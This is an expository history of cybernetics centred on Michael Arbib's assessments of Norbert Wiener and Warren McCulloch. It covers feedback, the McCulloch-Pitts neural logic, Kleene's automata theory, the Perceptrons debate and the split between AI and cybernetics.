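# Michael Arbib on the legacy of cybernetics, Norbert Wiener and Warren McCulloch

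## Arbib, his two teachers and the science they founded

Michael Arbib (born 1940) is a mathematician and brain theorist who earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Norbert Wiener and worked there with Warren McCulloch. Wiener and McCulloch were among the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field flourished in the late 1940s and the 1950s. It influenced control engineering, computer science, neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI), though few people now call their work cybernetics. Arbib works on what he calls brain theory, the use of mathematical and computer models to explain how brains produce behaviour. For six decades he has also written about his teachers' legacy in brain theory and AI.

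### What cybernetics set out to do

Wiener named the field after the Greek word for steersman in his 1948 book *Cybernetics, or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. He meant the word to cover "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”* also gives a broader definition from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, for whom cybernetics was a theory of machines that dealt with ways of behaving rather than things. On either definition, it hardly matters what a system is made of, and the same mathematics should apply to a gun turret and a spinal cord if they behave alike.

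The idea of feedback made this plausible. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures a room's temperature and turns the heater on if the room is colder than that. The heater warms the air, which changes the reading, and at 20 degrees the thermostat turns the heater off. It responds only to the difference between the set and measured temperatures and needs no information about the weather or an open window. Each action changes the difference that determines the next action, so cause and effect run in a circle. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

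An arm reaching for a cup works in much the same way. The eyes and the sense organs in the muscles report where the hand is, the nervous system compares this with the position of the cup, and the muscles move the hand to close the gap. But nerve signals take time to travel, and the delay can make the hand overshoot. Suppose the hand starts 10 centimetres short and each correction covers half the gap last reported. With up-to-date reports, the gap shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, then 1.25. If every report is one step old, the second correction is still based on the original 10 centimetres and brings the hand to the cup, and the third moves it 2.5 centimetres past the cup. If each correction covers the whole of the outdated gap, the hand swings 10 centimetres to either side of the cup and never settles.

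Doctors had seen such swings in their patients. As a young neurologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York in the late 1920s, McCulloch saw many people with the tremor of Parkinson's disease. He and a fellow intern argued over whether the tremor came from signals travelling round the loop from spinal cord to muscle and back, or from something inside the brain that oscillated and drove the muscle. They knew too little about the delays in the nerves to decide.

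In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch credited the engineer Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime assistant, with what he called the central notion of cybernetics. To fly a plane to its destination, a pilot needs information about the outcome of his last action, and it does not matter what physical quantity carries that information. The thermostat and the arm both depend on such information, though one runs on electric current and the other on nerve impulses.

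It also gave scientists a respectable way to talk about purpose. Biologists had long distrusted explanations that appeal to goals, because a goal lies in the future and cannot cause anything in the present. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, says they sought to explain behaviour that looked purposeful by ordinary causes alone. A feedback loop allows such an explanation because both the "goal", which is a setting in the system, and the error signal exist in the present.

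### Wiener and McCulloch

Wiener (1894–1964) came to the subject as a mathematician. A child prodigy, he earned a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen and spent most of his career at MIT. He had wanted to be a biologist, but poor eyesight and clumsy hands kept him from experiments. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024), an early influence was a visit with his father to the laboratory of Walter Cannon, the physiologist who developed the concept of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping quantities such as its temperature steady. Homeostasis later became a central idea in *Cybernetics*.

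Wiener's own contribution grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner must aim where the aircraft will be. Wiener treated the flight path as an irregular series of noisy measurements and looked for the best forecast based on past measurements. If x(t) is the position at time t and the shell flies for a time T, the forecast of x(t + T) is a weighted sum of the positions observed so far, with weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. Wiener and Bigelow worked first on linear forecasts like this one, then on nonlinear ones. The same reasoning applies to recovering a message from noise on a telephone line. Prediction, communication and control thus became branches of one statistical theory.

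As a student, McCulloch (1898–1969) told his Quaker philosophy teacher that he wanted to find out what a number is, that a man can know it, and what a man is, that he can know a number. He studied philosophy and psychology, then went to medical school to learn how brains work. In the 1930s he joined the physiologist Dusser de Barenne at Yale. They applied strychnine to small patches of the cortex, recorded where the electrical activity spread, and mapped the pathways from one region to another. According to *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, these maps led him to hypothesize that nerve impulses moving along such pathways generate all cognition, from perception to consciousness. He named this line of research experimental epistemology.

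McCulloch made his name with a theory he developed with Walter Pitts, a logician still in his teens, whom he met after moving to Chicago in 1941. Their 1943 paper "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" described the nerve cell as a unit that is either on or off, and analysed networks of these units as machines that compute with logic. McCulloch had already told Wiener that, as a first guess, brains are digital computers, and Wiener liked the idea.

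The two men's circles soon merged. Pitts went to work with Wiener, and Wiener later arranged for McCulloch to join MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Wiener and McCulloch's friendship did not last. Umpleby mentions a break, while McCulloch recalled only that Wiener rarely had time for the group's meetings once his book was out. In Umpleby's account, Wiener's cybernetics passed into electrical engineering, while McCulloch's became "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer along with the system observed. He traces AI to a third line, that of Alan Turing and John von Neumann. This tidy division is not neutral, since Umpleby is a former president of the American Society for Cybernetics, which he says carries on McCulloch's tradition. But McCulloch himself counted AI among the fields that cybernetics had inspired.

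### McCulloch's story of the many sources

McCulloch wrote his recollections in 1969, the last year of his life. He traced the field back to René Descartes, who had spent eight years on dissection in Leiden and pictured nerves as bundles of fine tubes filled with liquid. Descartes thought that a pulse of pressure ran down a tube and made the muscle contract, and that a thread inside the tube then signalled back to close a valve. As far as McCulloch knew, this was the first description of feedback. Descartes also thought that the nerves could not carry a whole picture from the eye to the centre of the brain, so a sequence of pulses must convey it, resembling the scene no more than words resemble the things they describe. McCulloch saw an early theory of coding in this, though he knew he was interpreting a seventeenth-century idea in terms of Morse code.

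McCulloch also drew on engineering and genetics. R. Hartley of Bell Laboratories was trying to measure how much information a noisy line can carry. The geneticist T. H. Morgan puzzled over the gene, which is both a lump of matter on a chromosome and something like a message that can exist in many copies. An engineer on McCulloch's staff in Chicago showed him James Clerk Maxwell's paper on governors, which keep an engine at a steady speed, and a 1934 paper on amplifiers that use feedback to stay stable.

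For years McCulloch could describe information passing through successive ranks of nerve cells, but not a loop in which the last rank fed back to the first, because a signal then seemed to cause itself. He later realised that he had overlooked delay. A signal that comes back arrives at a later moment, so there is no contradiction. He also needed loops to explain medical conditions that seemed to sustain themselves. Epileptic activity persists in a piece of cortex that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain, and pain can persist in a limb after its amputation. When McCulloch met Pitts, Pitts was already working on the mathematics of activity in closed loops.

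The new science gained an audience through ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation held and McCulloch chaired between 1946 and 1953. He capped attendance at 25 and tried to invite two people from every discipline, so that each speaker would have at least one listener who knew the jargon. He remembered the first five meetings as intolerable; some participants left in tears and never came back. Only the last five meetings have published proceedings.

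McCulloch, himself a participant, wrote that cybernetics "was born in 1943, christened in 1948". Elsewhere in the same essay, he said that it began with Descartes, and that it was born when Bigelow made his remark about information. He could not date his own first meeting with Wiener more closely than 1940 or 1941. Still, 1943 has good support, because the paper on purpose and the paper on nerve nets both appeared that year, and *Genealogies of organizational closure* takes the same pair as its starting point. Of Arbib's two teachers, Wiener stood for the first paper, which is about a body that acts in the world and corrects itself, and McCulloch for the second, which is about a network that computes.

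### Arbib's route

Arbib was a child when all this happened. He was born in England and grew up mostly in Australia, where he studied pure mathematics at the University of Sydney. In the abstract of a Prague talk, *From Neural Networks and Automata to Architecture*, Arbib (2021) recalled that reading papers on cybernetics, neural networks and automata had "derailed" his devotion to pure mathematics. His undergraduate thesis became a journal article in 1961, "Turing Machines, Finite Automata and Neural Nets". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. A finite automaton has only a fixed number of internal states, and its next state depends on its present state and its input. With this article, Arbib took up the logical side of cybernetics, McCulloch's side, before he had his doctorate.

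MIT awarded him his doctorate in 1963. His first book, *Brains, Machines, and Mathematics*, grew out of lectures he gave in Sydney in 1962. The International Arts + Mind Lab's *Q&A* with him dates the book to 1964, while a reading list from the ANU School of Cybernetics gives 1962, perhaps because of the lectures. According to the biography on the website of CARTA, a research centre on human origins, he then spent five years at Stanford before moving to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, where he became founding chairman of the computer science department in 1970. He joined the University of Southern California in 1986.

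These dates limit what Arbib can report firsthand. According to McCulloch, Wiener found the mathematical problems he had set himself too hard and spent most of his last four years, from 1960 to 1964, on philosophical questions, often ethical ones. Arbib, then a student, knew him during this period. For the 1940s, Arbib relies, as later historians do, on documents and on what older colleagues told him.

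### Six decades of looking back

Arbib began writing about this history when Wiener died in March 1964. He wrote an obituary with Jack Cowan, who had worked in McCulloch's laboratory on how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. By then people were already asking whether the field had achieved what was promised. That same year, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski put the question in the title of his review of Arbib's book.

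Arbib then went on a lecture tour of Europe and the Soviet Union, which led to *A partial survey of cybernetics in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union* (1966), a report on the state of the field with sketches of its leading figures. He offered it as a personal impression. He found that "cybernetics" there covered nearly everything to do with information processing, from biophysics and computer technology to machine translation. Umpleby relates that some Soviet officials hoped for a theory with which to run a planned economy, and that the government funded the research generously. In the West the term was becoming less popular. The historian Kline writes in *Wiener, Norbert* that scientists there came to doubt the rigour of cybernetics and its universal claims during the 1960s.

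In 1972 Arbib published *The Metaphorical Brain*, subtitled *An Introduction to Cybernetics as Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory*. The subtitle presents these two younger fields as what cybernetics had become.

The retrospective pieces came later. James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld recorded a long conversation with Arbib in Providence in September 1993, *Interview with Michael A. Arbib*, for their oral history of neural network research, and printed excerpts in their book *Talking Nets* in 1998. Arbib then wrote an essay on his other teacher, *Warren McCulloch's Search for the Logic of the Nervous System* (2000), and a memoir of more than sixty pages, *From cybernetics to brain theory, and more* (2018). The most recent piece, *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), makes an argument about the present. It appeared in *Biological Cybernetics*, a journal founded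 in 1961 as *Kybernetik*, and the "again" in its title refers to the subtitle of his 1972 book.

### Where readers of this history disagree

Nearly everyone accepts the outline above. The first dispute is over what McCulloch's theory was for. The philosopher Piccinini (2004) points out that biophysicists were already doing mathematics on networks of nerve cells in 1943. The theory was new because it used logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain what such networks do. That could make it a theory of the mind, a theory of real nerve tissue, or a piece of mathematics about idealised machines, and each would be judged by a different standard. The *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works calls it "certainly wrong" as an account of nervous action, but still valuable, as Niels Bohr's mistaken model of the atom was.

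People also disagree about why AI separated from cybernetics. Umpleby dates the split to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College and attributes it to different aims: physiologists wanted to understand cognition, while engineers wanted useful machines. *The Birth of Cybernetics* emphasizes a conflict between two views of the brain, as an organ of thought and as an organ coupled to the world by feedback loops.

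Arbib has the most at stake in the remaining question, whether AI still needs the study of brains. He believes that researchers in each field can learn principles from the other. But he grants that much of the success of today's AI comes from backpropagation, a learning method that is not biological, and that large language models are very different from brains.

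## What Arbib makes of McCulloch's logic of the nervous system

McCulloch had an early form of the idea behind the 1943 theory long before he met Pitts. In the 1920s, while studying medicine, he imagined a smallest possible mental event, which he called a psychon. A psychon either happened or did not, and it happened only if its cause had, so each one carried information about the past. In 1929 he noticed that nerve impulses behave the same way. A nerve cell fires fully or not at all, and only if something has excited it. If an impulse stands for a statement such as "something warm touched the skin", connections between cells can combine statements as the words "and", "or" and "not" do. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, cautions that this story comes from McCulloch's later essays, and that historians have no record of the work from the time.

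### From neurons to logic

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, replaced real nerve cells with much simpler units. Each unit is on (1) or off (0). Time advances in equal steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on another. The wiring never changes. In modern notation, x₁(t), x₂(t) and so on are the states of the neurons that feed a given neuron, w₁, w₂ and so on are the strengths of their connections, and θ is the threshold. The neuron fires at time t + 1 if

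w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … ≥ θ

In the original theory, the weights are numbers of synapses, so a cell that makes three synapses on another counts three times. One active inhibitory synapse keeps the neuron silent, however much excitation arrives at the same time. Later versions usually give inhibitory connections negative weights, which strong excitation can outweigh. Experiments had not yet shown which rule real neurons follow, but McCulloch and Pitts argued that their conclusions would hold either way, because for any net that works under one rule, there is a net that gives the same results under the other, though it may take longer.

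A neuron with two inputs, a and b, each with weight 1, acts as an AND unit if its threshold is 2, because it fires only if both inputs fire. With a threshold of 1, it acts as an OR unit and fires if at least one input does. If the threshold is 1 and b is inhibitory, the neuron computes "a and not b". Two neurons, one computing "a and not b" and the other "b and not a", can feed an OR unit, which then fires if exactly one of the inputs fired two steps earlier. Computing "not a" alone is harder because a net with no activity stays inactive. The net can signal the absence of a only if some other neuron is already firing.

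With these parts McCulloch and Pitts could solve two problems for nets without circles, in which no signal ever returns to a neuron it has passed through. The first was to work out what a given net will do. They wrote down the condition under which each neuron fires, then replaced every neuron mentioned there with its own condition until only the neurons at the sense organs remained. This process always ends if the net has no circles. The second was to find a net that produces a given behaviour, which they did by adding neurons for each "and", "or" and "and not" in the behaviour's description. John von Neumann adopted this technique to design digital computers, and engineers still use a version of it.

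McCulloch and Pitts's own example was an illusion in which a person may feel heat when a cold object touches the skin very briefly. They drew a net with a receptor for heat, a receptor for cold, and one neuron for each sensation. The heat-sensation neuron fires one step after the heat receptor does. It also fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago, which is what a very brief touch produces. The cold-sensation neuron fires if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that other nets could produce the same illusion, and they did not claim to have found the actual circuit in the nervous system.

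### Nets with circles

A net without circles keeps a trace of an event only while signals are still passing through it. A neuron that excites itself can keep one for ever. Give it a threshold of 1, a connection from an input a and a connection from its own output:

x(t + 1) = a(t) OR x(t)

If x starts at 0 and a fires once, at step 2, then x becomes 1 at step 3 and stays there. The neuron's state now shows that a has fired but not when, since a pulse at step 3 instead would have led to the same state by step 4. An OR unit also loses information, because its firing does not show which input caused it. McCulloch and Pitts concluded from these two losses that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

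Circles also allowed McCulloch and Pitts to imitate learning with fixed wiring. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, rewrites their example in modern notation. A neuron responds to input b from the start, but to input a only if a and b have fired together before. Pavlov's dogs similarly came to salivate at a sound that had accompanied food. In the net, a loop stores the fact that the two inputs once coincided, so no connection has to change. McCulloch and Pitts said this was a formal equivalent of learning, not an explanation of it. They took real learning to be a lasting change in the nervous system.

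A net of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, since each neuron is either on or off. The present state and the input determine the next state through the firing rule, so the net is a finite automaton. Two states are enough to track whether the number of pulses is odd or even. But no fixed number is enough to check whether a run of pulses on one line, of any length, is followed by an equally long run on another. A net of three neurons has at most eight states, so at least two of the nine possible runs of zero to eight pulses must leave it in the same state. If runs of three and seven pulses do so, a net that accepts three pulses on the second line as a match for three will also accept them as a match for seven. With more neurons, the same failure occurs at longer runs. A Turing machine avoids it by marking its tape once for every pulse, which requires a tape of unlimited length because the runs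 can be arbitrarily long.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape, and with devices to read it and act on it, could compute whatever a Turing machine can, and that a net without a tape could compute only some of it. They called these results easy to show, but gave no proof. As Piccinini points out, many later writers have credited them with proving that the nets alone are as powerful as Turing machines. McCulloch helped to spread the mistake when he said in a 1948 letter that such nets "can compute any computable number". He also correctly compared the nets to a Turing machine with a finite tape, in a passage that *Genealogies of organizational closure* quotes.

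### Arbib's verdict

Fields and Abbott (1963) reprinted the paper in *Information Storage and Neural Control*, as an appendix to the proceedings of a neurologists' meeting in Houston, with a one-page introduction by Arbib. McCulloch's collected works carry the same introduction under a new title, *Comments on a Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. In this version Arbib says that the paper still merits reading "almost forty years" after publication, where the 1963 text has "almost twenty". The assessment is otherwise the same, so the later version repeats the view Arbib held when he was just finishing his doctorate.

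He considered the paper's account of the physiology valid in all its essentials and the most readable one available. He also admired the theory of nets without circles and the closing discussion. But he found the section on nets with circles, which McCulloch and Pitts had meant only as a sketch, incomplete, hard to read and full of errors. He partly blamed the notation, which they had taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. McCulloch agreed. When the Yale philosopher F. S. C. Northrop asked him about the paper, he said that using Carnap's symbols had been like doing "long division with Roman numerals".

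Arbib referred readers to the logician Stephen Kleene for a sound theory of nets with circles. Kleene had found the 1943 treatment obscure and thought he had a counterexample to it, so he started afresh. He asked which patterns of input over time a net can recognise, and found that they are those he called regular events. These are patterns built from simple signals by putting one pattern after another, allowing either of two patterns, and repeating a pattern any number of times. For example, "an odd number of pulses" is regular, but "equally many pulses on two lines" is not. Kleene also defined finite automata in general and proved that McCulloch-Pitts nets have the same power. Arbib credited Irving Copi, Calvin Elgot and Jesse Wright with a more elegant version of the theory, published in 1958.

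Arbib cited his own 1961 article to fill the remaining gap, the link to Turing machines. Once Kleene had shown that nets and finite automata are equivalent, a net could replace the automaton that reads and writes on a Turing machine's tape. Arbib was therefore reviewing a theory he had helped to complete, and he treated it mainly as mathematics. His verdict on the mathematics has lasted. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* credits the line of work from McCulloch and Pitts through Kleene with enormous influence on linguistics and computer science, where programmers still search text with "regular expressions". The same article calls it an apparent dead end for neural computation, in which Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network that learns, proved more fruitful.

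Arbib's praise of the physiology is harder to accept. Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist who introduced Pitts to McCulloch and helped draw the paper's figures, recalls in *Warren and Walter* that McCulloch knew the theory was not even a caricature of any real nervous process. Grossberg, in *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks for Perception, Learning, Cognition*, objects that on-off units cannot represent the continuously varying activity of the brain. He began modeling that activity with differential equations in 1957, before he had heard of McCulloch and Pitts.

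The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Arbib was praising the paper's opening survey of what physiologists knew. That survey includes details the theory built on it leaves out, such as how a neuron's readiness to fire falls after an impulse and slowly recovers. Arbib also did not consider the on-off neuron a good likeness of a real one. *Neurological Models and Integrated Processes*, by McCulloch, Arbib and Cowan, calls the 1943 model "grossly simplified" and notes that it ignored disturbances in how individual neurons work.

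### The paper Arbib ranks higher

In *A Note on How We Know Universals*, Arbib regards a 1947 paper by Pitts and McCulloch, rather than the famous one, as McCulloch's best work on the brain. The 1947 paper is about how a person can recognise a shape, such as a square, at any size, position or angle. Arbib prefers it because it combines bold theory with experimental evidence.

One proposal in the 1947 paper was that the brain applies a whole set of transformations to what the eye receives and averages the results. A small example shows why this could work. In a ring of four cells, the pattern 1100 means that neighbouring cells 1 and 2 are active. As the pattern shifts round the ring through all four positions, cells 1 and 2 are both active in only one of them, so the average is one in four wherever the pattern started. For the pattern 1010, they are never both active, so the average is zero.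 The average thus distinguishes the two patterns while ignoring their position.

The other proposal was to bring the image itself into a standard position. When something appears to one side, the eyes turn until they point at its centre of gravity. If two equally bright spots lie 10 and 20 degrees to the right, that centre is at 15 degrees. Pitts and McCulloch proposed how the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain that helps to direct the gaze, could produce this movement. Its layers form a map, and activity spread across the map determines the movement, so no single cell has to combine the information and control the eyes.

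Arbib conceded that later experiments did not seem to have confirmed the averaging theory. He still valued the 1947 paper, in part for the research it prompted. Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve and published the results in 1959. As Kay recounts, they found four separate channels that carried information about local patterns in the image, rather than simply its brightness, as one might have expected. The 1947 paper had predicted different processes for the mammalian cortex, but Arbib noted that the frog study grew out of it. He also took from the paper a picture of the brain as a layered computer, organised for action, whose parts work together without a central executive. He considered this picture central to cybernetics.

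Lettvin read the 1947 paper differently. He thought it described only how a brain might recognise shapes, and that people who went looking for its circuits had taken it too literally. He also reports that McCulloch came to regard laboratory neurophysiology as useless for testing any theory of how brains produce minds. To explain why, Lettvin imagines an investigator studying a computer made of circuit cards. The investigator records from its wires, stimulates some cards, pulls out others and traces the connections. A repairman works like this, but he will not learn from it what problem the computer is solving. On this view, one must first invent a mechanism and only then compare it with the brain. Pitts instead took up experiments, because he thought nobody had yet described well enough what a mechanism would have to explain. Arbib's preference for the 1947 paper puts him between McCulloch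 and Pitts, since he wanted theory and experiment to keep correcting each other.

### Why biologists left it alone

Few neurobiologists took up the 1943 theory. Lettvin (1985) blames the profession in *Warren McCulloch and the Origins of AI*, which later opened the collected works as the *Introduction to Volume I*. He complains that physiologists could write a long treatise on nerves without mentioning mental processes, and compares this to a book on the kidney that leaves out urine. In his view, even a wrong theory should have excited a field that had no theory. The people it did excite went on to found AI. McCulloch supported them but kept his distance from their work, because he felt that a logical machine alone, however cleverly programmed, would come to nothing. He spent years looking for a different logic, first with three truth values and then with probabilities.

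Piccinini's simpler explanation is that the theory made no predictions physiologists could test and explained nothing they could observe. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later experiments. This explanation fits the evidence better than Lettvin's complaint does. Biophysicists were already working in the field, including Nicolas Rashevsky's group in Chicago, where Pitts had trained, so it was less empty than Lettvin suggests. Lettvin also misremembers when he says that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew of Turing's work in 1943, because their paper mentions Turing machines by name.

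According to Piccinini, the theory was really about the mind. McCulloch wanted to solve the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts can belong to a physical body. To do so, he and Pitts simplified neurons until chains of impulses matched chains of logical inference, and they assumed that each impulse has a content, as a sentence does. Piccinini thinks the simplification gives no good reason to accept the assumption, since a circuit can follow the pattern of a valid argument without any of its pulses being about anything.

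He also finds circular reasoning in how people later used the theory. McCulloch and Pitts had simplified neurons in order to describe the brain in terms of logic and computation, and others then cited the result as evidence that the brain computes. Computing had been one human activity among many, like cooking or walking, but after 1943 people could regard it as what a brain does all the time.

Piccinini lists Arbib and Lettvin among the intellectual heirs who still see the solution of the mind-body problem as McCulloch and Pitts's great contribution. He cites Arbib's essay *Warren McCulloch's Search for the Logic of the Nervous System* (*Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*, 2000). If Piccinini reads the essay correctly, Arbib credits the theory with far more there than in his early commentary, which deals with its physiology and mathematics and does not mention the mind-body problem. Piccinini's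 objection does not affect Kleene's theorems or Arbib's own, which hold whether or not an impulse means anything.

### Command and control

The historian Lily Kay asked why such a theory appeared and succeeded when it did. She argues that people in each age remake the mind in their own terms, and that McCulloch and Pitts remade it as a system of signals and commands just as war was bringing together computing, automatic control and communication theory. She shows how close McCulloch was to the armed forces. His Illinois laboratory held contracts for research on chemical and biological warfare, and an American officer called him "the High Priest of Cybernetics" in a letter of 1962. In 1947 Northrop had warned Wiener that militarists would decide what the new machines were used for.

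This evidence concerns the theory's later history more than its origin. The letters date from after the war. Kay counts Claude Shannon's theory of information among the influences on the 1943 paper, but Shannon published it in 1948. McCulloch said he had been applying logic to neurons since 1929. Piccinini finds a more immediate source in Rashevsky's group, whose members idealised nerves much as physicists treat gas molecules as billiard balls. Pitts had already built a theory of networks in which every signal takes the same time. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) likewise examines the institutions behind the collaboration as well as the ideas.

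Kay grants that most of McCulloch's tools were old but says he combined them in a new way. Her account also explains why physiologists ignored the theory, which Lettvin only laments, while Wiener and von Neumann, who both did war work on control or computing, saw its use at once.

Kay and Arbib do disagree about McCulloch's late work on the reticular formation, a core of densely connected neurons in the brainstem that helps to switch the brain between sleep and waking. McCulloch and William Kilmer called it a "command and control system" in a 1969 title that Kay cites, and Lettvin compares McCulloch's idea of it to a military headquarters. Arbib presents the same work as one of the most interesting examples of control without a central executive. Both descriptions can be true, since the region may command the rest of the brain even if no cell inside it is in charge. But a reader who knows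 only Kay's account would expect a chain of command, whereas Arbib found an alternative to one in McCulloch's work.

### A chemical descendant

*Wetware network-based AI* (2026) proposes a chemical route to embodied cognition, for use in robots as well as in AI. Arbib's commentary did not consider this kind of AI, but the programme traces it to the 1943 paper and what it calls the "network cybernetics" of McCulloch and Pitts, which rests on McCulloch's hypothesis that nerve impulses generate cognition. The programme seeks to understand cognition by building a hypothesis into a working model, then testing and refining it. An earlier article, *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, interprets McCulloch and Pitts similarly.

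The 1943 paper gives this programme some support. What a McCulloch-Pitts net computes depends on how its units are connected, so any material that can switch on and off and pass signals could in principle implement one. However, McCulloch and Pitts left out chemistry itself. They believed that electrical and chemical conditions change a neuron's threshold, but argued that these changes do not affect the logic. If they were right, a chemical network may be cheaper or sturdier than an electronic one, but it will not compute anything that an electronic one cannot. To show that chemistry matters to cognition itself, the wetware researchers would have to reject the argument that allowed McCulloch and Pitts to treat the nervous system as logic.

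## Why AI left cybernetics, and the middle position Arbib proposed

Arbib said in an interview with the International Arts + Mind Lab at Johns Hopkins, apparently in 2017, that AI grew out of cybernetics. In the 1960s it left the biological side of cybernetics behind and took up symbolic processes, which suited the digital computers of the day. Those computers were serial, meaning they carried out one instruction at a time. Arbib's slogan was that the brain may look like a bowl of porridge, but that does not make it a "cereal computer". Many regions of a brain are active at once.

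When Arbib quotes Wiener's definition in the interview, he adds a word in brackets, so that cybernetics becomes the study of control, "[computation]" and communication. With that word included, AI is plainly an offspring of cybernetics, though its founders were less willing to say so. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy (2000) recalled that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Marvin Minsky, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth meeting with McCarthy and others, said that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him but Wiener had not. The founders of AI were thus closer to McCulloch's computing network than to Wiener's self-correcting body.

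McCarthy dates the intention to separate AI from cybernetics to the mid-1950s, earlier than Arbib does. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, likewise credits the Dartmouth meeting with distinguishing AI from several related efforts. Arbib's later date fits the years when research practice also separated.

Accounts from the symbolic AI side support Arbib on the role of the computer. McCarthy remembers Dartmouth as the first public occasion where people stressed programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the key to AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the leading advocates of symbolic AI, had already written programs by then. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, explains how hardware suggested their idea of a symbol. Each place in a computer's memory has an address, and a program that holds the address can reach whatever is stored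 there, so the address stands for something else, as a symbol does. "We have been led by the evolution of the computer itself," they said. They regarded this as a discovery about intelligence, while Arbib sees it as an adaptation to the available machines.

### What "Perceptrons" proved

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the networks Frank Rosenblatt had popularized. Many readers took it as proof that artificial neural networks must fail even at simple tasks. In *Schemas vs. Symbols*, Arbib (2021) objects that the proofs applied only to simple perceptrons, which have a single layer of adjustable connections. He cites his 1969 review of the book to support this, so the objection does not depend on hindsight.

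The standard illustration is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single McCulloch-Pitts neuron has to compute it from inputs a and b, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- Both inputs are off and the unit stays silent: 0 < θ
- Only a is on and the unit fires: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only b is on and the unit fires: w₂ ≥ θ
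- Both inputs are on and the unit stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

If w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ, their sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. But the last condition requires the sum to be less than θ. No choice of weights and threshold can meet all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

A second layer removes the difficulty, because an OR unit can combine one unit for "a and not b" with another for "b and not a". McCulloch and Pitts could have wired such a net by hand in 1943, but training one was harder. A learning rule can compare the output with the right answer, but there are no given right answers for the units in between. *A Cybernetic View of Artificial Intelligence* (Mira and Delgado, 2006) describes the solution that spread in the 1980s: replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth function, so that the error at the output could be traced back to the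 inner layers.

Arbib is right about the proofs, but Minsky and Papert also gave an opinion that went beyond them, that extensions of the perceptron would prove sterile. Readers who gave up on all neural networks were following that opinion. The book was not disinterested either. The Open University's *Conclusion* on symbolic AI and cybernetics quotes Papert's later admission that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that "money was at stake". Researchers in the area had interpreted the results in various ways. Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy for the journal *Social Studies of Science*, attributes the accepted reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authority and control of resources.

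Sources also disagree about how much damage the book did. According to the Open University, it stopped most research into neural computing for fifteen years. Mira and Delgado write only that the book and the growth of symbolic AI slowed this research, and they list work that continued, such as Teuvo Kohonen's associative memory of 1972 and Christoph von der Malsburg's self-organizing nets of 1973. Either way, the book appeared in 1969, too late to have caused a separation that Arbib places in the 1960s and that McCarthy was planning before 1956.

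### Other explanations of the decline

Cybernetics was declining before AI became a rival. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, considers the original movement over by 1954. Wiener and von Neumann had both left the Macy conferences by 1951, two years before the last one. Malapi-Nelson reviews several explanations for the decline, which can be checked against what happened in Britain. The Ratio Club, an informal dining and discussion group for British cyberneticists, met regularly until 1951, four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, then held a last reunion in 1958.

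Competition from symbolic AI for funding may help to explain why neural networks lost ground in the 1960s, but it came too late to explain why cybernetics broke up. The British group never had official government funding to lose. In the United States, by McCarthy's account, AI was fortunate to get new money from ARPA, a new military research agency, after the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued around 1960 that the armed forces were building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. By then, the Macy conferences had been over for years.

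Another explanation is Wiener's abrupt break with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin in 1951. Malapi-Nelson, drawing on Wiener's biographers, traces it to a story Wiener's wife told him about how McCulloch's young colleagues had behaved towards the Wieners' daughter. Lettvin regarded the story as a fabrication. The break devastated Pitts, who burned his unfinished doctoral work. It also deprived the American group of its best-known member, but it does not explain why the British meetings dwindled at about the same time.

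Malapi-Nelson prefers a philosophical explanation. Ashby widened the idea of a machine to include learning and adaptation, and von Neumann found serious limits in the McCulloch-Pitts model of the brain. Both men meant to advance cybernetics, but in Malapi-Nelson's view their contributions undermined it from within. A difficulty for this view is that cybernetics kept its name and standing in the Soviet bloc, where the theory was much the same.

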